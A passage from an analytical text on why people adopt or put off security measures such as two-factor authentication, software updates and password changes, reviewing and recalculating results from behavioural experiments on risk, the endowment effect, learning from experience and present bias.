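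When they signed up, participants read that their account had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of being hacked. The site then offered them 2FA, which would text them a code at every login, and stated that it would prevent either 50% or 90% of hacking. A computer script hacked accounts at random and emptied them. Participants knew there were no real attackers.

Redmiles and colleagues calculated the benefit of 2FA as

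benefit = protection × risk × $5

With a 20% risk and 50% protection, the benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × $5, or 50 cents. The cost is the time that 2FA takes, valued at the average Mechanical Turk wage of $4.97 an hour:

cost = (time to set up 2FA + time spent on it at each login) × $4.97 an hour

Elsewhere, the paper puts the cost of setting up 2FA at about 6.5 cents, or 47 seconds, and the cost of each login at about 3.9 cents, or 28 seconds. (The printed formula multiplies these amounts by the wage again, but its totals are correct only if the amounts are already in dollars.) Over a game with four or five logins, 2FA therefore cost a participant 22 to 26 cents.

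The researchers could afford to test only five of the six combinations of risk and protection. The table shows the benefit of 2FA in each, calculated first with their formula and then by assuming that the account faced the stated risk on each of five nights.

| Stated risk of hacking | Stated protection from 2FA | Benefit, risk applied once | Benefit, risk applied on five nights |
|---|---|---|---|
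| 1% | 50% | $0.025 | $0.12 |
| 1% | 90% | $0.045 | $0.22 |
| 20% | 50% | $0.50 | $1.31 |
| 50% | 50% | $1.25 | $1.03 |
| 50% | 90% | $2.25 | $3.71 |

The last column matters because Redmiles and colleagues say they ran the hacking script every evening, while their formula applies the risk only once. An account with a 20% risk each night has a 33% chance of surviving five nights (0.8⁵), and so a 67% chance of losing the money. With 2FA, the nightly risk is 10% and the chance of loss over five nights is 41%. The difference of 26 percentage points is worth $1.31 if a hack always takes $5. With a 50% risk and 50% protection, the benefit is lower than the formula gives, because an account with 2FA would probably be hacked anyway.

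Other details suggest that the one-off figure is closer to what happened. If the script had applied the full risk every night, it would have emptied roughly 55 of the 150 accounts, assuming that participants were spread evenly over the settings. Only 43 people failed to finish the second game, so even if all of them had been hacked, about a dozen other hacked people would have come back to play it. The paper reports that fewer than ten people who had been hacked or lost money came back. Participants also read a single percentage and probably took it to cover the whole game.

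### Mistakes in both directions

In the first game, 51% of participants turned on 2FA. The researchers invited them to play again five days later, with a new account and a new, randomly chosen setting. Of the 125 people who completed the first game, 107 completed the second.

| Risk group | Better choice | Utility-optimal choices, first game | Utility-optimal choices, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
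| Lowest | Decline 2FA | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | Depends on the setting | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | Turn on 2FA | 63% | 75% |
| All participants | | 48% | 58% |

The paper's introduction gives two figures for the medium group, 58% and 69%. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson explain in a poster on the same experiment, *Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?*, that the 69% covers only people who had turned on 2FA.

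At the lowest risk, two-thirds of participants accepted 2FA in the first game, spending over 20 cents' worth of time to save an expected 2.5 cents. At the highest risk, 37% turned it down, giving up an expected $2.25 to save about 25 cents' worth of time. Giving too much weight to immediate costs could explain the refusals at the highest risk, but not the acceptances at the lowest. Overweighting small probabilities cannot explain those acceptances either, because on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, halving a 1% chance of losing $5 is worth only about 4 cents to a typical person.

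Simpler reasons could explain why participants accepted 2FA at the lowest risk. They did not yet know how long it would take, and the mistake cost them about 20 cents at most. They may also have thought they were expected to say yes in a study of a bank's website. Some of those who refused it at the highest risk may have had a good reason too, because turning on 2FA meant handing over a phone number and the cost formula includes only time.

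The medium group is the hardest to interpret. The researchers could not time people who had declined 2FA, so they assumed that it would have cost them twice the average. On the figures above, that is 44 to 52 cents, about the same as the 50-cent benefit at a 20% risk, so whether a person in this group chose well depends on the assumption. At the average cost, or if the hacking risk applied every night, 2FA was clearly worth having.

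Redmiles and colleagues found that people made better choices when the risk was higher. The better choice was to decline 2FA at the lowest risk and to use it at the highest, so the share of people who used it can be worked out from the share who chose correctly. In the first game, 67% turned it on at the lowest risk and 63% at the highest. People who accepted 2FA two times in three without reading the stated risk would have produced nearly the same results, choosing correctly 33% of the time at the lowest risk and 67% at the highest.

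In the researchers' regression model, which covers all the settings, people shown a higher stated risk were more likely to turn on 2FA (odds ratio 2.31, 95% interval 1.22 to 4.38). This is hard to reconcile with the almost equal use of 2FA at the two extremes, though the small samples may explain the mismatch. If the settings filled evenly, each extreme had about 31 people, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

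In the second game 54% used 2FA at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest, which looks more like a response to the stated risk. Redmiles and colleagues describe the improvement as learning. The groups were even smaller in this game and included few people who had lost money in the first.

### The pull of an earlier choice

People's choice in the first game was by far the best predictor of their choice in the second. The odds of turning on 2FA were 83 times as high for those who had used it before, which means roughly nine in ten people made the same choice both times. The researchers had assigned new risks at random, so many people repeated their choice even though the risks they were shown had changed.

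Redmiles and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stick with one's first decision. Fixed habits would explain the result equally well, since someone who always uses 2FA, or who never gives out a phone number, would choose the same way twice regardless of the first game. To show that the first choice itself has an effect, the researchers would have had to turn 2FA on for a random half of the participants in the first game and let everyone choose in the second.

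Some participants do seem to have learned from the time they spent logging in. Controlling for their earlier choice, people who had taken longer to log in during the first game were slightly less likely to turn on 2FA in the second. This effect was no longer significant once the model also included the stated risk, the protection and the starting balance. That fuller model explained 61% of the variation in second-game choices, and the earlier choice alone explained 35%.

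The 61% is less reliable than it sounds because the model fitted nine terms to 107 people. The 95% interval for the effect of the earlier choice runs from 2.19 to 487, and the interval for the effect of stated risk runs from 0.57 to 373. Because the interval for stated risk extends below 1, the direction of that effect in the second game is uncertain.

People who chose strong passwords for the bank were no more likely than others to turn on 2FA, nor were people who scored highly on a questionnaire about their security intentions.

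### Money already in the account

People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since giving up a possession counts as a loss. In the first game of the bank experiment, participants who started with $5 had 2.3 times the odds of turning on 2FA as those who started with $1. For example, if 40% of the $1 group had turned it on, that ratio would mean 61% of the $5 group did. The difference was larger when 2FA offered 90% protection.

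The starting balance also made people slightly more likely to choose well, with an odds ratio of 1.25. In the second game, its effect on 2FA use was not significant.

Redmiles and colleagues interpret the first-game result as an endowment effect, but the two groups had different amounts to lose. A hack on the first evening took $5 from one group and a dollar or two from the other, though the benefit formula uses $5 for both. Someone who cared only about the money at stake would also have been more willing to protect the larger balance, especially early in the game.

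In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) report a field experiment on privacy in which every group had the same two options. They gave gift cards to women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh for filling in a survey. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 card, while others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 card. Another group chose between the two without first receiving either.

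| What the shopper was offered | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| The anonymous card, with the option to swap | 52.1% |
| A choice, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| A choice, with the anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| The $12 card, with the option to swap | 9.7% |

These shoppers all faced the same two final outcomes, yet the share who preferred privacy to $2 varied fivefold. When the anonymous card was also worth more, 96% of another group took it, so the shoppers evidently understood the offer. The endowment effect is therefore real in this setting. It may be caused by inertia rather than loss aversion, as David Gal suspected in the mug experiments, but swapping took only a moment, which makes inertia a less likely explanation.

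In *When 25 Cents is too much*, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) had earlier found very little willingness to protect personal information. They gave 47 people, mostly students, a quiz and recorded their weight. Participants could then accept money to have either their quiz result or their weight read out to the room, and pay to stop the other from being read out. The sum was 25 cents for some participants and $1 for the rest.

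Participants accepted 43 of 47 offers to buy their information, and paid to protect it in one of 47 cases. Nobody turned down an offer of 25 cents. When asked afterwards to name their own prices, they wanted $7.06 on average to reveal their quiz score but would pay only $0.80 to keep it private. Ten named a selling price that contradicted the choice they had just made.

Grossklags and Acquisti caution that having a quiz score or one's weight read out may have been too mild an intrusion to matter. The loss was also certain and nearly immediate, unlike most security harms. But their point that people would pay less to protect something than they would demand to give it up still applies to security. A user who will not take ten minutes to install an update may still refuse to sell the same protection for $3. Refusals to pay therefore tend to understate how much people value what they have.

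Christin and colleagues measured the price people accept to give up protection, which the endowment effect should make higher than the price they would pay for it. One cent was still enough for many workers to run the program. The endowment effect cannot explain so low a price, which makes it more likely that those workers saw little danger in the program.

People do not always become more careful when they have money to lose. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), participants earned rewards for hacking tasks but would lose all their winnings if they tried another task and failed. The researchers saw no sign that anyone stopped in order to keep their winnings.

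### Who would gain from 2FA

Redmiles and colleagues used their cost figures in a thought experiment about Mechanical Turk itself. They supposed that the site offered 2FA at every login and that workers withdrew their earnings once a week, so a hacker could take one week's pay. The protection was 50%, as in the less protective version of the game. The weekly benefit is then

benefit = 0.5 × yearly risk of hacking × weekly earnings ÷ 52

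A worker who earned $741 a week on the site and faced a 20% yearly risk would gain $1.42 a week from using two-factor authentication (2FA). The researchers estimated that 2FA costs 34 cents a week for someone who logs in daily, 18 cents for three logins a week and 10 cents for one. 2FA is therefore worth using for the $741 worker, but not for someone who earns $52 a week at the same risk and logs in daily, because the gain would be only 10 cents.

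They then applied this to a population in which a quarter of workers had weak passwords and a 20% risk, and the rest had a 1% risk. These shares and risks were invented. The figures in the table are in dollars a week per 1,000 workers.

| Policy | Cost | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses 2FA | $275 | $148 | −$126 |
| Only those who gain from it use 2FA | $32 | $128 | +$96 |
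| Nobody uses 2FA | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Most workers in the example earn little on the site, and the time they spend on 2FA is worth more than the money it saves. Protecting only the workers who gain from it delivers 86% of the benefit at 12% of the cost, which supports Herley's advice to concentrate on the people most at risk.

The weekly costs are overstated, however, because they count the 6.5-cent cost of setting up 2FA every week, although a worker sets it up only once. Spreading that cost over a year cuts the weekly cost for someone who logs in once a week from about 10 cents to 4. For a worker earning $741, the yearly risk above which 2FA pays for itself falls from 1.5% to about 0.6%. With daily logins, it falls from 4.9% to about 3.8%. Giving 2FA to everyone would then cost about $212 a week instead of $275 and still lose money, but about half as much.

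The estimated benefit is probably too low as well, because it leaves out the time and distress of recovering a hacked account. By the researchers' figures, a worker who earns $52 a week and logs in daily would need a 68% yearly risk of being hacked for 2FA to be worthwhile. Ten hours of recovery time at $4.97 an hour comes to almost a week's earnings, so counting it would nearly halve that threshold.

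Redmiles and colleagues suggest that websites could do this arithmetic for their users and recommend 2FA only to those who would benefit. To do so, a site would need to know how often similar accounts are hacked. Without that figure, users mostly have to rely on their own past experience.

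## Simulations in which users learn the risk by experience

Unlike the players in the simulated bank, users at home can judge the risk only from their own experience, and on most days nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose a user faces 50 updates, each of which costs $3 of working time and removes a separate 1% chance of losing $500. Installing them all costs $150. Refusing them all costs $250 on average, but the chance of avoiding an attack every time is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. About three in five people who always refuse end up $150 better off than someone who installs every update, and they have experienced nothing to suggest that they chose badly. The rest lose $500 or more.

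Psychologists call a choice based on stated odds a *decision from description*, and a choice based on outcomes a person has experienced a *decision from experience*. People often choose differently in the two cases, even when the odds are the same.

### Reading the odds and meeting them

Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) asked people to choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons on a computer screen. One always paid $3. The other paid $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Participants had to learn this from the payoffs, and 63% chose the risky button. When Kahneman and Tversky had described the same choice to people in words, only 20% took the gamble.

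Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, Barron and Erev's learned from experience and chose many times. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, separated these two differences. They gave 100 students in Haifa problems of this kind. Half read the odds. The other half pressed the buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, to see the outcomes, and then made a single choice for real money. The table shows four of the six problems.

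| Sure option | Gamble | Rare event | Took the sure option after reading the odds | Took the sure option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 64% | 12% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 52% | 80% |

The choice in the top row most resembles the decision to install a security update. Most people who read about the 10% risk paid to avoid it, as prospect theory predicts for small stated probabilities, but most people who sampled it did not. In every row, people who had sampled chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was.

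Much of this comes from how little people sampled. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times before choosing, or about seven times per button. With so few presses, a student is more likely to see too few rare events than too many. In the problem in the top row, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 others. Recent draws also counted for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

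One objection, made in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, is that such experiments vary what people know as well as how they learn it. A student who never saw the loss of 32 was unaware of it, which is different from giving it too little weight.

The objection applies less to an experiment in which people had both the odds and the experience. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, describes a study that offered people a choice between losing 1 shekel for certain and a 5% chance of losing 20. They chose 25 times and began to see the results after the fifth choice. People took the gamble 49% of the time before they saw any results and 65% of the time after five rounds of results. Both options lost 1 shekel on average, so neither choice was a mistake, but a few uneventful rounds had moved people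 towards the risk.

Erev explains the shift by assuming that people rely on only a few past outcomes when they choose. At a 5% risk of loss, most samples of up to 13 outcomes contain no loss, and at a 1% risk, most samples of up to 68 contain none. A user who thinks back over the last dozen ignored updates will usually remember no harm.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* drew on a dozen years of further research and confirmed that people decide systematically differently when they read about a risk than when they learn it by experience. This gap may help to explain why people so often accept protection from risks they have only read about. Two-thirds of the bank's players turned on 2FA when told the risk was 1%. In *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*, 4,800 people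 in four countries chose protection and insurance, and often took more protection than its expected benefit justified.

### Learning to put off an update

Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues applied this research to software updates in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020). In two of their experiments, participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials each. They lost 100 points if security failed, and updating removed that risk. The update always cost 10 points for some participants, while for others it started at 10 points and had some chance of becoming free later.

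The best strategy was to update at the first opportunity, even when a free update might follow. If an update protects the system for the rest of the period, spending 10 points on it at the start is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is above about 1% a trial. Waiting one trial for a free update could save 10 points, but it exposes the player to one more chance of losing 100. In a simple version of the game, waiting is therefore better only if a free update is more than ten times as likely to appear on the next trial as a failure is on this one.

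The game was hard to learn because most periods can reward the wrong choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of failure is 3% a trial. A player who never updates gets through 74% of periods unharmed and finishes each of those 10 points ahead of someone who updated. But failures in the other periods bring that player's average loss across all periods to 30 points, three times the 10 points deducted for updating.

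Participants updated less, and scored worse, when the cost of updating varied. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues trace this to two tendencies. Periods when updates were free slowed participants' learning of the best strategy, presumably because they had just benefited from waiting. Many participants also behaved as if they had planned to update when the cost fell and then forgot. This second tendency bears on the claim that users give immediate costs too much weight, because a free update has no immediate cost except the effort of clicking.

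Participants also updated less when they had experience before choosing, so the researchers suggest asking users to pick a default policy before they gain any. Another suggestion is to replace free updates with automatic ones, which users can't forget to install. Telling participants that automatic updates existed made them update less by hand, but this effect disappeared with experience.

Rajivan, Aharonov-Majar and Gonzalez (2020), in *Update now or later?*, gave participants a simulated job in which attacks were unlikely but expensive. Participants could pay a high price to install a security update at once, or wait to install it free and stay exposed until then. The price varied, and the best choice was again to update immediately.

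Participants instead delayed more as they gained experience. The cost was visible from the beginning, so participants who simply gave it too much weight should have delayed immediately. The growing delay fits better with participants concluding that attacks rarely happen, although boredom with the task could also explain it.

People were still more likely to wait when the update took more points, and risk-takers were more inclined to leave the system as it was. Waiting lost points on average, but a person who enjoys a gamble may accept a lower average for the chance of losing nothing, so the risk-takers did not necessarily make a mistake. The experiment's "optimal" choice is the one that earns the most points on average, which is not necessarily best for every player, given their preferences.

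In a repeated game of the same kind, Shieh and Rajivan (2021), in *Influence of Cumulative Risk Priming on Security Update Decision Making*, tested whether telling people how small risks add up would keep them from learning to delay updates when no attack occurs. A 1% risk per period, for example, comes to about a 40% chance of at least one attack over 50 periods. The message changed people's choices only briefly, and they quickly learned to delay or skip the update.

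Studies that ask about updates only once would miss this. Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens (2024), in *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates*, asked people how long they would wait before updating. The average answer was around 30 days without extra information, and fell to within two weeks when people saw a score for how serious the risk was. Each person answered for every scenario and could see that the later ones contained more alarming information, which may have suggested the expected answer. None of them experienced weeks in which the risk score stayed high and nothing went wrong.

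### After an attack

Erev reports results from people who chose 100 times between a sure payoff and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. Their response to that outcome was weakest three trials after it happened and strongest 11 to 16 trials after it. This suggests that people hit by a rare loss went back to the gamble for a while and became cautious later. By the reasoning above, a user who has been attacked should instead become more careful first, then relax as the attack recedes.

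Erev and his colleagues think people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Suppose a gamble pays 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10, so it loses points on average. At the 64th trial, someone whose last three results were all good has about 44 similar moments to look back on, while someone with one loss among the last three has fewer than five. Often none of those few moments was followed by a loss, so the gamble looks profitable about 60% of the time, compared with just under half the time with the larger sample.

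Barron and Yechiam, in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found instead that people chose more cautiously right after a bad event, even though they rated a repeat as less likely. They saw a similar pattern in people's beliefs about risk immediately after suicide bombings. They also found that people can overestimate how often a rare event happens while choosing as if it were rarer than it is. Surveys of perceived risk may therefore be a poor guide to the choices of users who have just been attacked, and a user who overestimates a risk may still ignore it.

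The two sets of results differ on the first few trials after a loss, and neither shows how long a real victim stays careful. In these games, the odds of another loss usually stay the same after a loss. A real attack can raise them, since a criminal who has one password may try it on the victim's other accounts. A short period of extra caution can therefore be sensible after a real attack, even if it would be an overreaction in the game.

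Organisations can also let users experience an attack without the damage. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, ran a field experiment with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Some received information about phishing, some went through a simulated phishing attack, and some got both. Information and simulated experience each substantially reduced the share of employees who later gave away their password, and combining them did not reduce it further.

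Information worked here, whereas the effect of Shieh and Rajivan's message about cumulative risk soon wore off. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Once employees recognise the trick, keeping a password to themselves takes almost no effort, but every update takes time, and each week without an incident is another reason to skip the next update.

### Points and real losses

Losing 100 points in a game does not feel like losing a thesis or ten years of photographs, and the effect of a real loss may last longer. But a failure in a game shows up at once and has an obvious cause, unlike many real attacks. Real users therefore get even less feedback than players, which should make them less careful.

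In the games, an update only takes away points, but a real update can also move familiar buttons or break a program. In *Betrayed By Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed non-expert Windows users and found that after a bad experience with one update, they often refused later ones, including security updates. Users see the trouble an update causes but not the attack it prevents, so they learn far more from experience about the drawbacks of updating than about the benefits.

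Real attackers also choose when to strike. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) studied a security game in which players must consider when to act as well as whether to. Simulations with a fixed risk on every trial leave out the attacker's timing, which determines how dangerous a delay is. Real prompts reappear until the user deals with them, which should make forgetting less common than in the simulations, unless users learn to dismiss them without reading.

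These differences matter for judging whether waiting for a free update is a bias. For the writer with the noon deadline, the ten minutes cost $3 at eleven in the morning and nothing if the computer installs the update overnight. If the 1% chance of losing $500 is spread evenly over the year, each day of delay adds an expected loss of about 1.4 cents, so waiting until that night is clearly the better bet. Waiting is still better if the writer might forget and go without the update all year, as long as the chance of forgetting is below about 60%.

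Delaying an update can cost more than it saves if attackers rush to use a newly announced hole. If the whole year's risk falls in the first week, a day's delay costs about 71 cents, so waiting until tonight is still worthwhile, but waiting five days costs more than the $3 it saves. In the simulations, people kept waiting even when it was a losing strategy. But the researchers chose the prices and risks that made it one, so the results do not show that a user who presses "Remind me later" also loses by waiting.

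## Studies of why users put security off

A user who clicks "Remind me later" on an update may simply have been asked at a bad time. A writer with a noon deadline, for example, has a good reason to postpone it at eleven. But the user may instead be present-biased, giving extra weight to any cost that falls today, and may postpone the update many times, each time sincerely meaning to install it the next day.

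Researchers can hardly tell these explanations apart from a single delay, because waiting one day adds only 1.4 cents of expected loss. At that rate, an unbiased user should wait if waiting saves even three seconds of work. But a very slight present bias is also enough to explain the delay, since someone who counts tomorrow's costs at 99% of today's already prefers tomorrow. The explanations make different predictions only when a researcher controls the timing or follows the same user over several days.

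| Situation | The request was badly timed | The user is present-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Every day is equally convenient | Installs at once | Puts it off day after day |
| The user can schedule the update for tonight | Accepts | Accepts |
| The scheduled time comes, and the user can still change it | Goes ahead unless something has come up | Puts it off again |
| The user can choose between a binding date and a changeable one | Prefers the changeable date | Prefers the binding date, if aware of the habit |

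Most of the evidence comes from situations like the second one, where both kinds of user do the same thing. A user who declines an update at a busy moment and then forgets about it also looks like a procrastinator, and a reminder would help that user.

### Offering a later date

Frik, Malkin and colleagues (2019), in *A Promise Is A Promise*, tested two ways of letting people delay a security step, a reminder and a commitment device that set a later time for the step. In both online experiments, participants imagined seeing a message on their computer and said which button they would click.

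The first experiment showed 300 participants from Prolific a message recommending that they turn on automatic updates. Everyone could turn them on or ignore the message. One group could also set them to turn on in a week, and another could ask for a reminder in a week. About 53% of participants said they already had automatic updates, and the researchers analysed those participants separately. The table shows what the others chose.

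| Choice of people without automatic updates | No option to delay | Could commit to next week | Could ask for a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn them on now | 9.1% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Delay | | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Ignore | 90.9% | 79.2% | 34.2% |

The 12.5% who committed were only about six people. With roughly 47 people in each group, the fall in "ignore" answers from 90.9% to 79.2% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Frik and colleagues' test seems to compare all the groups and answers at once, so it does not show that this fall was more than chance. The effect of the reminder, however, is far too large to be chance.

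People who already had automatic updates had to imagine that they did not. Without an option to delay, 71.4% of them chose to turn updates on now and 28.6% ignored the message. When they could also commit to turning updates on next week, 26.2% did so, 54.8% chose to act now and 19.0% ignored the message. Most of those who committed to next week would apparently have acted at once if they had not been able to delay.

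Present bias could explain why these people moved to next week, but it explains the other group's refusals poorly. Turning on automatic updates takes a few clicks. The main inconveniences come later, when the computer restarts at an awkward time or an update changes a program, and a present-biased person would give them less weight. Many people without automatic updates may have turned them off on purpose. Frik and colleagues cite a study by Mathur and Chetty in which a third of participants had done so, and these people were more likely to have had bad experiences with updates. Such people may have chosen "remind me in a week" as a polite way to refuse.

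### Updates, backups and 2FA

The second experiment had 734 participants from Mechanical Turk, divided between Windows and Mac users. Each saw one of three messages, offering a security update, a tool for automatic backups, or 2FA for their Mechanical Turk account. Frik and colleagues left out people who already used automatic backups or had 2FA on their Amazon account. As before, some participants could only accept or refuse, some could ask for a reminder, and some could commit to a time. In this experiment, they could enter any time they liked. The table shows how many chose "Don't ask me again".

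| Message | Users | No option to delay | Reminder | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Windows | 81% | 39% | 57% |
| Update | Mac | 60% | 15% | 34% |
| 2FA | Windows | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| 2FA | Mac | 64% | 34% | 58% |

Both the reminder and the commitment reduced outright refusal of updates, and the reminder reduced it more. The reminder also worked for 2FA, but there the commitment worked only for Windows users. The 2FA message appeared in a web browser and was the same on both systems, so there is no obvious reason for the difference. Each of these groups had only about 40 people, so chance may account for part of the difference.

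For backups, the reminder reduced refusals among Mac users, and nothing else had a significant effect. The commitment did not help at all. Some participants had objections that a more convenient date would not address. One wrote, "I don't have anything important enough on my personal computer to back up". Another thought the message looked like an advertisement and would have scanned the computer for viruses afterwards. Each backup group had only 28 to 36 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

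Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more security. Without an option to delay, people who wanted to install the update that evening had to choose between acting now and never being asked again. Almost any third button would have drawn some of them away from "Don't ask me again". In most groups, the delay button also reduced the share who chose to act immediately. Several participants without this button said they chose "now" because they would otherwise forget.

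Frik and colleagues argue that commitments have an advantage over reminders, because everyone who commits will eventually act, while a user can ask for reminders forever. This is true of an update that the computer installs by itself overnight, but not of 2FA, which users have to set up themselves and can put off again when the time comes.

### Reasons for waiting

Two researchers sorted the participants' written explanations. Of those who put off an update, 83% blamed inconvenient timing, compared with 62% of those who put off 2FA and 56% of those who put off backups. Frik and colleagues conclude that the options worked best for updates because present bias was the main reason people delayed them.

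The 83% figure is at least as good evidence for bad timing as for present bias. The researchers treat the interruption of a primary task as an example of present bias, but an interruption does disrupt work, and often disrupts it less later in the day. *Increasing Users' Cyber-Security Compliance by Reducing Present Bias*, CPS-VO's description of the grant behind this research, attributes procrastination both to weighing costs and benefits badly, which is a bias, and to the annoyance of being interrupted, which is not.

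The times people chose are more informative than the reasons they gave. The most common choice was "tomorrow", followed by the evening. About a third of those who delayed named a condition instead, such as finishing with the computer for the day. People who pick the evening or the end of the working day are choosing a time when a restart causes little disruption, as the bad-timing explanation predicts. "Tomorrow" fits present bias better, because tomorrow is usually no more convenient than today. Frik and colleagues suggest that it may also be a stock answer to many kinds of request.

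Bad timing probably had less effect because participants imagined the message arriving after they had finished the study, when it would not interrupt their task. Those who still wanted to wait may have had other work planned, or they may have been putting off the effort.

### Following through

Frik and colleagues could not see whether anyone who chose "later" would ever act. *Protect Me Tomorrow* (Peer, Frik and colleagues, 2024) addressed this in a series of online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. The security step was to change a compromised password, one that attackers may already have. Some participants could promise to change it later or ask for a reminder.

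Adding an option to delay considerably increased the share of people willing to change the password eventually. It did not reduce the share who chose to change it immediately, as it had in the earlier study. Marx (2024), in *A reminder to change compromised passwords*, a news report on the research, says more cautiously that there was no considerable reduction. The results may differ because a compromised password is a specific and urgent problem, so people who are ready to deal with it have less reason to wait than people offered a routine update.

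Most users who promised to change their password later, or asked for a reminder, followed through, and reminding people of their earlier commitment increased the share who did. The option to delay therefore increased the number of passwords changed overall. This is the best evidence that users who put off a security task may still do it.

The result does not show why people put off changing their passwords. Busy people would follow through because they had found a better moment, while present-biased people might do so because the promise or the reminder overcame their bias, as a commitment device should. The extra effect of reminding people about their commitment suggests that forgetting was part of the problem, though a reminder can also make people feel bound by their word. People also chose whether to promise, and those who did were probably more willing to change their password than those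 who refused.

The word "promise" may add little to the effect of a commitment. In *Promises on the go*, a field study outside computer security, people received a stamp and a postcard to mail back anonymously within a week. Of those who promised to do it, 54% did, compared with 52% of a second group whose commitment left out the word "promise". If security promises work the same way, users may need only to agree to a time, without any solemn wording.

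### Measuring impatience directly

If present bias causes delay, people who are more impatient in general should be slower to protect themselves. Søgnen and colleagues found no such link in their Norwegian survey with any of their three measures of discounting. This result counts less against present bias if the questionnaires measured it poorly.

The standard questionnaire has 21 questions about money. In one of them, a person chooses between 317 kroner tonight and 899 kroner in 14 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, the two are worth the same to someone with a discount rate of

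k = (899/317 − 1)/14 = 0.131 a day

Anyone who takes the 317 kroner has a higher rate than this. At the other extreme, anyone who prefers 899 kroner in 35 days to 878 kroner tonight has a rate below 0.0007. The other questions have break-even rates in between, so where a person switches from waiting to taking the money tonight gives an estimate of their rate.

For the first security questionnaire, Søgnen and colleagues replaced kroner with minutes spent on a security measure but kept the delays and the scoring. A person who chose 21 minutes now over 60 minutes in 14 days was therefore scored as impatient, like someone who took the smaller sum of money tonight.

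With costs, however, a very impatient person would choose the 60 minutes later, because he hardly cares about minutes two weeks away. Choosing 21 minutes now implies a discount rate below about 0.13. The scoring therefore seems to be reversed. At least half the employees always took the immediate option, which by the formula is the most patient set of answers available. They received the highest possible score, and Søgnen and colleagues report this as the highest average discount rate of the three questionnaires.

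If high scores on this questionnaire mean patience rather than impatience, it also makes sense that employees with higher scores had more positive attitudes to security (a correlation of 0.29). But reversing the scale does not support the prediction about behaviour, because it changes only the sign of the correlation between scores and the use of protections, which was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

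The answers are evidence against a strong present bias. Some of the choices were between amounts of time much closer than 21 and 60 minutes, such as 176 minutes now or 180 minutes in 35 days. Someone who weighted all later effort 0.7 times as much as immediate effort would put the task off in 11 of the 21 questions. Most employees seem to have preferred to do it sooner nearly every time.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Participants did not actually have to spend the minutes, and the questions were about time at work, which the employer pays for. Participants could also have got through the 21 similar questions, which came in a fixed order, by always picking the smaller number. The later option always took longer, whereas an update that takes ten minutes today usually takes ten minutes tomorrow. So a bias too weak to make someone accept extra work may still make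 them postpone the same work.

The other security questionnaire was about benefits. Employees chose, for example, between protection from 656 potentially successful attacks now and protection from 1,000 after four minutes. The delay stood for the time a security measure takes. The median discount rate was about 0.012 a minute, which means that protection loses half its value if it is delayed by 83 minutes. Money loses half its value after about 115 days at the median rate for money. Søgnen and colleagues describe the employees as more impulsive about security, but few people can care that much about an hour's delay. The employees probably found it hard to picture 1,000 attacks.

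### What the null result can bear

The behaviour score is also a poor measure of how long people put off a protection, because it partly measures how long they have had it. For each protection, employees scored from 0, if they never planned to use it, to 5, if they had used it for more than two years. Someone who joined the company last year and found 2FA already switched on could score 3, while a colleague who ignored requests for years before turning it on three years ago would score 5.

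Password managers and checking a sender's email address were the only protections that employers had not set up by default. These two should show the effect of impatience best, because employees could choose. But their correlations with the three discount rates were all between 0.02 and 0.11, and none was significant. With 135 people the margin of error is about 0.17, so a strong link between the discount rates and these answers is unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

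The attitude scale predicted behaviour better, partly because it also asks about behaviour. One of its six statements is "Generally, I diligently follow a routine about security practices." Everyone rated this statement after reporting which protections they used, and may have tried to be consistent. Job type may also have contributed, since employees in IT and information security scored higher than healthcare staff on both attitudes (23.1 against 19.5) and behaviour (21.5 against 17.1).

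Søgnen and colleagues suggest repeating the study on people's private devices, where employers do not set the defaults, and using logs instead of self-reports. Both changes would help, as would a better measure of delay, such as the number of days between a request and the user's response.

### Thinking one should and still refusing

Procrastinators agree that they ought to act. In *The Paradox of Choice*, Zhan, Durcikova and Galletta studied a related pattern that philosophers call *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. They surveyed 198 people through Prolific about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which includes 2FA. Participants first said what they thought they should do about MFA, then watched a short video in which either a bank or a social media site offered it, and said whether they would turn it on.

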